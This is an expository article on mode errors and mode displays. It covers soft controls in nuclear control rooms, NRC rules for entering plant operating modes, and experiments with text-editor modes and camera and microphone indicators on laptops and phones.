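The emergency feedwater valves at Three Mile Island each had a position light in a fixed place in the control room. In newer nuclear control rooms, operators run much of the plant from computer screens, where the same area can control a pump at one moment and a valve the next. Engineers call these on-screen controls soft controls. A screen can show more about each piece of equipment than a lamp can, including whether a person or the software is adjusting it. But the same button or number can have different effects depending on the mode.

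Researchers in South Korea have counted how often people make mode errors on soft controls. Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway have studied how operators work with highly automated plants, and whether showing operators what the automation is doing helps them.

### How a mode error arises on a soft control

A conventional switch has one position on the panel and one function, but a soft control acts through software, so its function can vary with the context. According to *Basic Human Error Probabilities in Advanced MCRs when Using Soft Control* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2012), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's technical report NUREG/CR-6635 lists multiple modes among the general characteristics of soft controls.

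Operators must also find a soft control before they can use it. *A Framework of Human Reliability Analysis Method Considering Soft Control* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of setting a flow to 20 litres per second. The operator presses a "Graphic" button, selects the feedwater system, selects valve HV304, raises the flow to 20 and presses "OK" to send the command.

That task involves no choice of mode, but some controllers can run in either automatic or manual. Suppose that a number entered in automatic mode sets the target water level in a tank, while the same number in manual mode sets how far a valve opens. An error could then develop as follows:

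1. An operator switches the controller to manual for a test and adjusts the valve by hand.
2. The operator moves to another screen. The controller stays in manual but is no longer in view.
3. An hour later, a colleague wants a water level of 50%, finds the right valve on the right screen and enters "50".
4. The valve opens halfway and stays there, whatever happens to the water level.

The screen may have correctly shown "MANUAL" whenever the controller was in view. The colleague's number would have been right in automatic mode, much as "33" would have been right at Strasbourg in flight path angle mode. An operator can also leave a conventional switch in manual, but the switch stays visible on the panel. On a computer, the operator has to open the right screen to see the mode.

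In this example, pressing "OK" would confirm the number without drawing attention to its meaning. A button reading "Open valve to 50%" would be harder to mistake for one that sets the water level. It would show the operator what the number meant just before the command took effect.

### Students in a simulated accident

The Korean researchers wanted error rates for safety assessments, which estimate how likely a plant is to have a serious accident. Existing figures came mostly from conventional control rooms. The researchers used "mode confusion" to mean performing the right operation in the wrong mode. This is a mode error rather than a false belief, so their count leaves out anyone who misunderstood the mode but took no action.

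Their largest set of results comes from 48 nuclear engineering students. Jang, Jung and Seong (2016) identify them as graduate students at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. The students worked in a mock-up of a digital control room on a simulated accident that combined the standard checks after a reactor shutdown, a ruptured steam generator tube, and control tasks from two other kinds of accident.

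*SCHEME (Soft Control Human error Evaluation MEthod) for advanced MCR HRA* (Jang, Jung and Seong, 2015) reports the following results. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the estimate.

| Type of error | Errors and opportunities | Estimated probability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right operation in the wrong mode | 8 of 648 | 1.2% | 0.67–2.1% |
| Incomplete operation | 6 of 700 | 0.88% | 0.42–1.6% |
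| Wrong device | 10 of 2,494 | 0.41% | 0.23–0.65% |
| Omitting a whole task | 5 of 1,274 | 0.41% | 0.18–0.77% |
| Wrong operation, such as "open" for "close" | 5 of 1,458 | 0.35% | 0.16–0.67% |
| Wrong screen | 4 of 2,062 | 0.20% | 0.08–0.41% |
| Omitting a step within a task | 2 of 4,799 | 0.05% | 0.01–0.12% |

Eight of the 40 errors were mode errors, although this type had the fewest opportunities to occur. Mode errors had the highest estimated probability of any type, but its range overlaps considerably with that for incomplete operations. Eight is also a small number, and a few careless students could have made most of these errors.

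An earlier experiment seems to contradict this result. In 2012, Jang and colleagues had 21 students handle a ruptured steam generator tube on a compact simulator based on Korea's Kori 3 reactor. The researchers recorded only one mode error, a rate of 0.085%, which was the lowest among the six types of error in carrying out operations.

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted opportunities for error. In 2012 they apparently divided every type of error by the same total, about 1,176 steps or 56 per student, although few of those steps can have involved a choice of mode. In the later experiment, dividing the eight mode errors by all 4,799 steps would give 0.17%, only twice the earlier rate. The later method is better for judging the risk at a step where the mode matters.

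The 2014 framework, published between these two results, used a much higher estimate of 6.5%, again the highest of any error type. It drew on the earlier experiments and some additional ones but did not give the number of mode errors behind the figure. The three papers put the chance of a mode error at between under 0.1% and over 6%. The 2015 figure of 1.2% is the most useful because it comes with a count and a suitable denominator.

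None of these rates came from licensed operators. Operators practise switching between automatic and manual control, so they might make fewer mode errors than students. But they might also act quickly from habit and check less. In its research on control-room tasks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed a similar problem by testing formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator after three large experiments with novices. Researchers need to check the Korean mode-error rates in the same way before anyone applies them to a working crew.

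Soft controls may also prevent some errors. In the 2012 experiment, students omitted 0.43% of operations, compared with 1% in a standard handbook based on conventional control rooms. The researchers took this as a sign that soft controls reduce omissions. The comparison is weak because the two figures come from different people and tasks. The researchers did not make a similar comparison for mode errors.

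### How many mode errors people corrected

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical study on the human error recovery failure probability*, also recorded whether the 48 students detected and corrected their errors. For each type of error, they estimated the probability that someone who made it would fail to recover.

The 2015 method multiplies this probability by the probability of making the error in the first place. In a worked example, an operator raises the water level in a steam generator by opening a valve, starting a pump and then keeping the level steady in automatic or manual mode. If *E* is the chance of an error and *R* the chance of failing to recover from it, the operator completes the last step successfully with probability

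1 − (*E*<sub>mode</sub>*R*<sub>mode</sub> + *E*<sub>incomplete</sub>*R*<sub>incomplete</sub> + *E*<sub>delayed</sub>*R*<sub>delayed</sub>).

The method then reduces the chance of failure at this step by a twentieth, because an operator who got the previous step right is slightly more likely to get this one right too. The whole task had a failure probability of 0.515%. Uncorrected mode errors can't account for more than that total, so

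0.95 × 0.012 × *R*<sub>mode</sub> ≤ 0.00515, which gives *R*<sub>mode</sub> ≤ 0.45.

The calculation therefore assumes that people correct at least 55% of their mode errors. The assumed share is probably higher, because other errors also contribute to the total.

People may have corrected these errors because they noticed the mode label or because the plant responded unexpectedly. The total does not separate the two, so it does not show how much the label helped.

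Choosing the wrong screen was apparently an easy error to correct. In the 2014 framework, Jang and colleagues assumed that people would fail to recover from only 1% of these errors, because students in the experiments had corrected most navigation errors. Someone on the wrong screen cannot find the device they are looking for, but someone using a controller in the wrong mode can still enter the command, because it is the right device and accepts it.

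### Showing more of the automation

Besides naming a mode, a display can show what the automation is trying to achieve and what it will do next. Human factors researchers call such a design transparent. The word is confusing because engineers in other fields use it for technology that works so smoothly that the user does not notice it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls the first sense "seeing into" the automation and the second "seeing through" it.

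They also reviewed tests of the most prominent model of seeing-into transparency. Chen and colleagues had developed it for people working with computer agents in military command and control. The model predicts that people will do better as a display reveals more about the agent, but the results were mixed:

| Measure | Effect of showing more |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as predicted, sometimes not |
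| Workload | Weak effects, or large effects on only some aspects of workload |
| Trust | Convincing results in some cases, but limited to parts of the data in others |
| Situation awareness, or understanding of what is going on | Small effects in one study and none in another; three studies reported no results |

The results were mixed partly because the experiments did not all test the same thing. Designers disagreed about which information belonged at each level of the model, even within the laboratory that had developed it. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted the tests to include a control condition without the added information. The results are a poor basis for predicting what a more detailed mode display would do in a nuclear control room, but they do not rule out a benefit.

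A 2009 Halden experiment, described in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), came closer to that setting. Its automation could take a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power. The operators were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant, and had to step in when a system failed. The experimenters varied how much the displays showed about the automation, as well as the staffing, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios.

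Skraaning and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that seeing-into transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. They do not think this always happens, and Skraaning and Jamieson had published an article in 2019 on the benefits of transparency for human performance. But the 2009 result is a serious objection to adding information every time operators misunderstand a mode. An explanation of one controller may help operators, but they could miss the one that matters if dozens are shown at once.

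The same experiment also provided evidence about whether operators lose track of a plant that runs itself. The researchers looked for signs of this in performance data, recordings and interviews, and an expert pressed a button when a crew seemed to have lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases, and experts examined each one. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

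### Automation that nobody sees

The alternative is to hide the automation and make it reliable enough that nobody needs to monitor it. Skraaning and his co-authors illustrate the danger with two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The aircraft had a system called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. On both flights a faulty sensor activated MCAS, and the pilots tried to counteract a system they could not see or understand.

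Boeing had considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but not one to show when it was active. Boeing later combined the failure warning with the one for another system. Neither the flight manual nor the training for pilots moving to the new model mentioned MCAS. A light for MCAS activity would have shown the crews that something automatic was moving the nose, but they would still have needed to know what MCAS was and how to stop it.

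Hidden automation can work well too. A car's electronic stability control compensates for a loss of traction without the driver's approval, and Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year. They also ask whether MCAS might have been safe without a display if it had required consistent readings from several sensors before activating. This check on mode entry would not have helped if the sensors had all given the same wrong reading.

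We cannot tell from the MAX crashes how much a display would have helped, because no crew flew the same failure with one. The crashes are a much stronger argument against hiding automation from the people expected to handle its failures. A nuclear operator who may have to take over from an automatic controller needs at least to know that the controller exists and how to switch it off.

### What counts as an automation failure

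More automation could make mode errors more harmful if operators become less able to step in. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Highly automated systems are expected to improve performance and reduce workload when they function properly, but leave people worse off when they fail.

The Halden researchers reanalysed two experiments that varied how much of an operating procedure a computer carried out. In the first, on a French simulator in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. According to the 2018 slides, the participants worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. One slide describes them as mostly engineers, but a later one describes them as licensed operators.

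Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews following realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. In the second experiment in the slides, also with licensed operators, the degree of automation had no clear effect on task performance or workload, and situation awareness did not show the decline that the theory predicts. The researchers warned that designers who relied on the theory could make systems less safe.

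Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues disputed that conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As the title indicates, they argued that although the degree of automation had made no difference, the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. Finding no harm is reassuring only if the crews faced the kind of failure the theory describes.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had not explained clearly enough what an automation failure is, and so disagreed about which failures were suitable for testing the theory. They used three aviation events to challenge a narrow definition and proposed a broader classification of the problems that automation causes for people.

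Mode confusion often occurs when the automation is working as its designers intended. The autothrottle at San Francisco, for example, did not malfunction when it stopped controlling the airspeed. An experiment that tests operators only with broken equipment would leave out such accidents. A fair test for a nuclear control room would also include a working controller that someone had left in manual.

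Other researchers extended the classification or questioned its value. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024) proposes a complementary classification based on whether people rely on skill, rules or knowledge. *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* extends the idea of failure to the larger system of people and technology. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) points out that classifying failures may not directly show how to prevent them, but could help testers identify hazards.

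The Halden researchers also found it hard to classify automation. In a 1998 study, experts rated six simulated scenarios as having a high or low level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the ratings by measuring how often and how long automatic devices were active and how much operators did by hand. They could justify almost any rating, depending on the formula they used. An operator would therefore learn very little from a single label such as "high automation" for a whole plant. Labels for individual controllers are more meaningful, but the operator has to keep track of many of them.

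### What US guidance can take from these experiments

NUREG/CR-6635 dates from 2000, before the Korean experiments. Jang and colleagues take three causes of soft-control errors from it:

- **Similar objects:** an operator confuses two controls that look alike or are close together.
- **Steps out of order:** an operator reverses or repeats part of a sequence.
- **A forgotten intention:** the screen has room for only a few displays at a time, so an operator loses sight of something that would have been a reminder. Designers call this the keyhole effect.

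The keyhole effect is the most relevant to modes, because a controller left in manual can disappear from view. This is a good reason to keep important modes visible on every screen, or to remind operators of them when they return to a controller, but these are design judgements. The Korean experiments measured errors on soft controls but did not compare mode displays, so they do not show which kind of label works best or how many mode errors a better one would prevent.

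The experiments provide better support for checking modes at particular steps. Students made mode errors in about one in 80 opportunities, and designers can identify in advance the steps where such errors are possible. Restating a command's effect only at those steps would interrupt operators much less often than restating it at every step. Researchers could test this by giving some licensed crews a permanent mode label and others the same label plus the restated effect, then comparing mode errors and delays.

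Studies of mode errors in working digital control rooms are scarce. Jang and colleagues ran their experiments partly because no database of basic error rates for soft controls existed. A simulated accident cannot show how often operators leave a controller in the wrong mode during months of routine work. Plants could start to measure this by recording each time an operator enters a value, reverses it and then changes the controller's mode. These records would miss errors that nobody noticed, but they would come from the people and equipment that the safety assessments are meant to describe.

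## Nuclear plant mode changes: entry by checklist and licence condition

A nuclear plant as a whole also has an operating mode, such as cold shutdown or power operation. In the United States, these modes are legal categories of plant condition that determine which safety equipment must be working, rather than automation settings that change what a button does. Operators seldom have reason to doubt which mode the plant is in, because it follows from a few measured quantities. The control of mode entry can therefore be examined almost separately from displays.

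The reactor at the Callaway plant shut down automatically on 15 February 2024. The US NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 15, 2024* (2024) lists the mode as "Power Operation" before the event and "Hot Standby" after it. There was a problem that night with an indication for the feedwater isolation valves, which the plant reported were confirmed closed, but nobody reported any doubt about the mode.

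### Six modes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model rules that plants can adopt into their licences. The 2021 revision of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* covers Westinghouse pressurised-water reactors and defines six modes.

| Mode | Name | *k*<sub>eff</sub> | Share of rated power | Average coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | 0.99 or more | Above 5% | No limit |
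| 2 | Startup | 0.99 or more | 5% or less | No limit |
| 3 | Hot standby | Below 0.99 | – | 350°F or more |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Below 0.99 | – | Between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Below 0.99 | – | 200°F or less |
| 6 | Refuelling | – | – | – |

*k*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the previous generation. When it equals 1, the reaction sustains itself, and engineers call the reactor critical. The power figures exclude the heat the fuel still gives off after shutdown. Mode 6 applies whenever at least one of the bolts that hold down the reactor vessel's lid is not fully tightened. The temperature limits are typical values that a plant can replace with its own.

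Mode numbers fall as a plant starts up, from Mode 5 or 6 to Mode 1. The plant enters Mode 4 when its coolant warms past 200°F, whether or not the staff have finished preparing. Nothing in the mode's definition physically prevents this, so a rule controls entry by specifying what staff must establish before they let the temperature rise.

### What condition 3.0.4 requires

Most of the specifications are "limiting conditions for operation". Each one states what equipment must be operable, or what limit the plant must stay within, and in which modes. A pump, for example, counts as operable only if it can do its safety job and the power, cooling water, instruments and controls it needs for that job are available.

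Condition 3.0.4 controls entry. If a plant does not meet a condition that applies in the next mode, it may enter that mode only in one of these circumstances:

- (a) the specifications would let the plant stay in the mode indefinitely with the fault, as long as the staff take the required actions
- (b) the plant has assessed the risk, found entry acceptable and taken any precautions the assessment calls for
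- (c) the specification for that particular item contains its own allowance

A companion rule requires that, before the plant enters a mode, its equipment has passed the tests that apply in that mode and the results are still current.

Both rules restrict moves towards power, but neither prevents a mode change that is part of a shutdown or that the specifications themselves require. Callaway went from full power to hot standby without anyone first having to show that the equipment for hot standby was operable. This answers the objection that entry controls could delay a change needed for safety.

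Such a one-way rule works only if one direction is usually safe, and pilots can rely on this less. Climbing away would have saved the aircraft at San Francisco if the crew had started earlier, but at Houston an unexpected command to climb began the sequence that ended in the crash.

### A heat-up from cold shutdown

Suppose a Westinghouse plant has just refuelled. Workers have tightened the last bolt on the vessel, and the coolant is at 150°F, so the plant is in Mode 5. The following are a few of the many checks it must pass on the way to full power.

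1. Before the coolant reaches 200°F, the staff confirm that the equipment for Mode 4 is operable. This includes a set of high-head safety injection pumps, which can force water into the reactor while it is under high pressure.
2. Before 350°F, they do the same for Mode 3. The emergency diesel generators must be operable, and so must the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies the steam generators when the main pumps are not running.
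3. In Mode 3, with the coolant at 500°F or more and all the main coolant pumps running, they time the fall of every control rod. Each rod must reach the buffer near the bottom of its travel within about 2.2 seconds. They also compare the rod position indicators with the positions the control system has commanded, and the two must agree to within 12 steps.
4. In the last four hours before the reactor goes critical, they check that the rod position at which they expect this to happen is within limits.
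5. Before power passes 5% and the plant enters Mode 1, they confirm that the core's measured reactivity is within 1% of the predicted value. They also check how strongly the chain reaction responds to a change in coolant temperature.

Some tests cannot be done before the plant enters a mode because they need the conditions of that mode. The rod test needs hot coolant, so the specifications place it in Mode 3, while the reactor is still safely below critical. For tests that need the plant at power, the specifications can allow time after entry. In one of their worked examples, the staff have 12 hours after the plant reaches 25% power to adjust an instrument.

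An entry control can test a display before anyone has to depend on it. In the rod position check, staff must compare the commanded position with the indicated one before the reactor goes critical, when a mismatch does little harm. The operators at Three Mile Island were not required to make such a comparison before relying on the relief-valve light.

A senior licensed operator on the shift determines whether the plant fails to meet a condition, and that decision normally starts the time limit for repairs. Plant management decides whether to enter a mode under exception (b). Under the industry's guidance, written procedures should name who carries out these risk assessments and who uses the results. Plants also use the independent verification that the regulator required after 1979.

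### What an entry check can miss

The checks rely on what the staff know about the equipment. A test counts if it is up to date and the staff know of no failure since. Plants may extend most test intervals by a quarter, so a test due every 92 days can wait until day 115. If the staff discover that they have missed a test, they can treat the equipment as operable for another 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer. They must have good reason to expect the equipment to pass, and must evaluate the risk if they wait more than 24 hours. Under these conditions, the overdue test does not have to stop a startup.

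A plant can enter a mode with broken equipment even when everyone follows the rules and knows which mode the plant is in. The missing information would be about a pump or a valve, so a better display of the plant's mode would not help, but a display of equipment status might. The NRC considered requiring such a display after Three Mile Island but did not require it for existing plants.

Entry checks also cannot catch a fault that arises later, such as the closed feedwater valves at Three Mile Island. The specifications rely on regular testing to find these faults. Once staff find one, they must repair it within a set time or take the plant to a mode that does not need the affected equipment.

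### Why the NRC relaxed the rule

Exception (b) is fairly recent. Before it, a plant with inoperable equipment could move up only if the specifications allowed unlimited operation in the new mode or contained a particular exception. In 2003 the NRC announced the broader rule in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's official journal, and invited plants to apply for it. In its press release, NRC (2003), the agency presented the change as the third of eight initiatives meant to keep its activities from burdening plants unduly. A plant adopts the rule by amending its licence. The two units at Sequoyah, for instance, applied in 2004, and the NRC approved their amendments.

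The Technical Specifications Task Force made the industry's case in *Increase Flexibility in MODE Restraints* (2002). It argued that one nearly finished repair could delay a whole startup, and that staff holding up a startup might hurry and make mistakes. The task force supported this with reasoning but did not count delays or mistakes, so the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

The old rule was also inconsistent with how plants operate at full power, where a plant usually has a limited time to repair a failed pump before it must shut down. In a letter to plants, the NRC described this time as a temporary relaxation of the single-failure criterion, the principle that a safety function should survive the failure of any one component. A plant at full power could keep running for, say, three days with a pump under repair, while an identical plant in hot standby could not start up with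 the same pump broken. The NRC used the risk already accepted at full power as its benchmark. If a system matters no more in the lower modes than in Mode 1, entering those modes without it for the same limited time should be no more dangerous.

The task force also argued that staying in a low mode is not always safer. In cold shutdown, electric pumps remove the heat left in the fuel. In hotter modes the plant also has steam, which can drive a pump during a power failure. NRC guidance makes the same comparison between Mode 4, where a steam-driven feedwater pump is available, and Mode 5, where cooling after a loss of outside power depends on the plant's own electricity supply.

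The NRC approved a later version of the proposal with its own evaluation, which it said did not endorse the industry's justification. It also excluded systems that could be more important in a lower mode than at full power. Groups of plant owners identified these systems by reviewing the available equipment, the work under way and the accidents that could begin in each mode. For Westinghouse plants, exception (b) is not available for the following entries.

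| Inoperable system | Modes the plant may not enter under exception (b) |
|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generators | 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 |
| Auxiliary feedwater, at plants that need it to start up | 4, 3, 2 and 1 |
| High-head safety injection | 4 |
| Protection against excess pressure in a cold reactor | 5 and 4 |
| Residual heat removal, which cools the shut-down reactor | 5 |

### How a risk assessment limits entry

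The risk that a fault adds depends on how much it raises the chance of core damage and how long it lasts. The NRC's notice gives the added probability as

(*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>) × *d*,

where *R*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly frequency of core damage with the fault present, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the frequency without it, and *d* is the duration in years. Suppose that a broken pump raises the frequency from 2 in 100,000 per year to 12 in 100,000, and that the repair takes three days. The added probability is 0.0001 × 3 ÷ 365, or about 8 in 10 million.

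Under the industry guidance that the NRC endorsed, a plant should not voluntarily enter a configuration that adds a risk of more than 1 in 100,000. The repair in this example would have to last more than 36 days to reach that level, and the time limit for the equipment would normally end the arrangement much sooner. The assessment can be qualitative instead of numerical, but it must take account of all the inoperable equipment that the specifications cover.

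A risk assessment considers more than a yes-or-no check does, but it also leaves more to judgement. Before the NRC adopted the proposal, several commenters described ways that judgement could weaken. One asked what would stop a plant from reusing old assessments until it routinely started up with broken equipment. The NRC replied that a plant could reuse an assessment that still fitted its condition, but had to re-evaluate it before each mode change. The danger is similar to that of people accepting a confirmation prompt out of habit, although an assessment takes much more work.

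Another commenter described a plant that enters a mode with a broken component, runs out of time to repair it, goes back down, reassesses the risk and enters the mode again. In the Federal Register notice, the NRC conceded that this is "feasible from a legalistic perspective" but said it would show the plant was poorly run and bring close scrutiny. When asked what would stop a plant from entering a mode in the hope of finishing a repair in time, the agency pointed out that forced shutdowns must be reported and that unplanned power changes count against a plant's record. These deterrents give managers a reason to refuse a doubtful entry, but they do not prevent one.

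One licensee argued that if the assessment found an entry acceptable, the NRC did not need to add that starting up with inoperable equipment should be the exception. The agency kept the statement, which dates from 1987, reasoning that plants should take any risk only when necessary. This is a sensible principle for entry controls in general, because operators may be permitted to enter a mode without needing to.

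### A gap between two rules

In 2009 the NRC found that exception (a) could permit mode changes that the agency had not intended. The exception allows a plant to enter any mode in which it could remain indefinitely with the fault. The industry had proposed that, after certain equipment failures, some plants should shut down only to Mode 4 instead of Mode 5. Stopping there was reasonable, given the advantages of having steam available. But combined with the exception, this change could have let a plant already in Mode 5 warm up into Mode 4 with the equipment still broken.

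The NRC asked the industry to close the gap, according to TSTF (2009). The task force added a note to every affected action stating that exception (a) does not apply when the plant enters Mode 4. Without the note, operators could have known which mode they were in, carried out every check and still started up with equipment that the regulator wanted repaired first. The correction had to distinguish between staying in a mode and entering it, and between entering it from above and from below.

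## Computer users and status indicators: experiments from text editors to browsers

Researchers can compare a better display with a stricter entry rule more easily in a text editor than in a nuclear plant, where operators cannot repeat the same startup under each condition. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) compared a coloured screen that showed the active mode with a foot pedal that users had to hold down to stay in the mode. Both reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more.

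Later experiments tested indicators that show when a laptop or phone is using its camera or microphone. Pilots and plant operators are trained to watch their displays, but the people in these experiments were reading, playing games or writing messages, and the indicator had nothing to do with their task.

### A pink screen and a pedal

The experiment used a simplified version of vi, a text editor known for causing mode errors. In navigation mode, the keys h, j, k and l move the cursor, but in insert mode they type letters. Standard vi did not show which mode was active, so users had to remember.

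Twelve expert vi users and twelve people who had never used it worked through passages of about 190 words, 75 of them in capitals, and typed "errorerror" after each word in capitals. Every few seconds a second computer beeped, and the user had to turn to it and click on a number, which gave people many chances to lose track of the mode.

Everyone worked under four conditions. In two of them, users pressed "i" to enter insert mode and Escape to leave it. In the other two, they held down the sustain pedal from an electric piano to insert text and released it to navigate. With each method, the screen stayed white in one condition and turned dark pink during insertion in the other. The pink always indicated the mode correctly and filled the user's view of the text.

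Both the pink screen and the pedal significantly reduced mode errors. The choice between pedal and keyboard accounted for 11.0 to 15.6% of the variation in error counts, and the screen colour for 4.1 to 4.8%. These are not the percentages of errors prevented. The higher figure in each range comes from counting unnecessary presses of Escape as mode errors, which is debatable because experts often pressed it just to make sure they were in navigation mode. Sellen and colleagues cautioned that the comparison depends on the signals they chose, and that a flashing screen might have been more noticeable.

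The researchers also measured how long people took to resume editing after an interruption, as a sign of uncertainty about the mode. People resumed sooner with the pedal than with the keyboard, but the pink screen made no significant difference to this time. Among experts, the pink screen reduced errors with the keyboard but was redundant with the pedal.

Experts made more mode errors than novices on average, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers suggested that experts had less need to be careful because they corrected errors so easily. That explanation would not apply to a cockpit, where some errors cannot be undone.

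### Why letting go matters

The pedal might have worked better simply because it left the user's fingers free for typing. The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 15 vi experts, using a screen that stayed white. It compared the keyboard and the held pedal with a latching pedal, which users pressed once to enter insert mode and again to leave it.

The held pedal produced significantly fewer mode errors than either alternative. The latching pedal was no better than the keyboard unless the extra presses of Escape counted as errors. Using a foot therefore did not alone explain the benefit.

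Suppose a user is inserting text when the second computer beeps. With the keyboard, the editor stays in insert mode while the user deals with the number, so pressing "j" afterward to move down a line types a "j" into the text. With the pedal, the editor stays in insert mode only while the user holds the pedal down, which the user can feel, and returns to navigation mode when the user lifts their foot.

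The pedal signals the mode and also ends it when the user lets go, whereas a label cannot end a mode the user has forgotten. The experiment did not measure how much each function of the pedal contributed. Sellen and colleagues proposed testing the sensation alone by applying pressure to a user's arm during one mode, without making the user maintain it. A vibration that told pilots about a mode change would be a similarly passive signal.

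Another weakness of the latching pedal was that the same press either entered or left insert mode, so a user who was unsure of the mode could not know what another press would do. Escape always led to navigation mode, so an unsure user could press it without checking anything. If a machine has a mode that is safe in most circumstances, a command that always leads to it is a simple protection.

Eleven of the 15 experts preferred the held pedal to both alternatives. But it caused small timing errors, in which someone pressed a key a fraction of a second before the pedal changed the mode. There were 18 with the held pedal and two with the latching one. Some people in the first experiment also thought their foot would eventually get tired.

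The researchers recommended held modes for short, frequent tasks that interrupt a longer one, such as holding Shift to type a capital letter. They expected more mode errors from Caps Lock, which stays on after the key is released. Held modes are poorly suited to an autopilot, whose modes may last for hours. If the accidental go-around mode at Houston had lasted only while the switch was pressed, it would have ended almost at once, but a crew abandoning a real landing would have had to keep pressing the switch while they flew the climb.

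### A sound with each keystroke

In 1986, Monk tried using sound to indicate the mode, arguing that people do not watch the display constantly while they work. Each keystroke made a sound that depended on the mode, and this reduced mode errors by a third, according to Sellen and colleagues.

The sound came only when the user pressed a key, so someone returning from an interruption had to act before hearing which mode was active. The sound could prevent a second wrong keystroke but not the first. This matters little if the first keystroke adds a stray letter, but much more if it deletes a file.

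Sellen and her co-authors suggested playing a continuous tone that differed between modes, so that users could identify the mode before acting. People might tolerate the tone during a short task but find it tiresome over a day's work, and they might stop hearing it.

### The light beside the webcam

The users of these editors chose insert mode themselves and knew that it mattered to their task. People may have no reason to check a laptop camera that they didn't turn on themselves. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested whether people notice the indicator light when the camera turns on unexpectedly.

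Researchers told 98 participants that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each participant read a passage, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a video on a laptop. At a random moment, the camera recorded for ten seconds and a blue light came on beside the lens. This happened again while participants answered questions on paper in front of the laptop.

| How the researchers measured noticing | During the computer task | During the paper task |
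|---|---|---|
| Participants mentioned the light or camera when asked if anything unexpected had happened | 27 of 98 (28%) | 0 of 98 |
| Participants picked the light from a list of possible events | 44 of 98 (45%) | 5 of 98 (5%) |
| Participants looked into the camera in the recording | 46 of 94 (49%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |

The recordings support the higher estimate for the computer task, because the list could have reminded people of something they had seen but not thought worth mentioning. Everyone who looked into the camera during that task did so within four seconds, so the light caught people's attention early or not at all, although a ten-second recording gave them little time to notice it.

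Some people who noticed the light may not have understood it. Of the 44 who picked it from the list, 20 did not also select the statement that the camera had begun recording. Participants could choose several answers, but Portnoff and colleagues acknowledged that some might have stopped at the first one that applied.

A camera can also be on while its light is off. Most webcam lights are wired to turn on with the camera, but software controls some of them. Other researchers had shown that an attacker could record through the cameras of older Mac laptops without turning on the light. The laptop experiment avoided this problem by using a light that worked correctly.

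### Dots on a phone screen

Phones now have similar on-screen indicators. Since 2020, iPhones have shown an orange dot when an app is using the microphone and a green dot when it is using the camera, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Orange and green dots on iPhone*. The green dot also appears when an app is using both, so it does not show whether the microphone is on.

Android introduced microphone and camera indicators in version 12 and a location indicator in version 17. Users can tap an indicator to see which app is responsible. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators*, the system treats microphone or camera use as active for five seconds after it ends, and location use for ten. Because the indicators show use rather than permission, an app can have camera permission indefinitely without triggering one.

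Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, tested Android's privacy indicator dot with 122 people, who used a simulated phone on their own handsets. The researchers first taught them about the indicators, along with other Android features, and made them repeat the lesson if they had not understood it. After each task, participants had to say whether and when the app had used the camera or microphone.

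In two tasks, the simulated app used the camera or microphone for no apparent reason. Four of 63 people noticed that the camera was active while they were publishing a post on Twitter, and two of 57 noticed that the microphone was active while they were choosing a song on Spotify, a combined rate of 5%. The researchers had excluded two other participants who reported hidden use when no dot was visible.

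Distraction does not seem to explain all the failures. The researchers showed the same people still pictures of the task, including one with the dot, and let them change their answers. Only six more people then identified the camera use, and only four more identified the microphone use. Some may have kept their earlier answers without studying the pictures. Experience with the indicators made little difference, since only four of the 33 people who regularly used Android 12 or later noticed the hidden use.

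When an app needed the camera and showed a preview of the picture, 93% of people with the dot and 92% without it recognised that the camera was in use. During a voice call, 75% with the dot and 61% without it recognised that the microphone was in use, but the researchers found no statistically significant benefit. People mostly relied on what the app was doing, much as the 747 pilots relied on the aircraft's speed and altitude, but they can't observe such activity when the use is hidden.

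In *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, Guerra, Milanese and colleagues tracked the eyes of 29 university students. During a quiz, the students looked at the standard indicator for an average of about one second out of the eight it was visible. During a game, they did not look at it at all. They looked at a pulsing disk for about two seconds in the quiz but only 0.2 seconds in the game. A coloured slider moving across the top of the screen attracted almost no attention in either task.

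The equipment could only roughly track where the students were looking, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the exact times are less reliable than the difference between the quiz and the game. An app that controlled the camera could wait to turn it on until the user was absorbed in a game.

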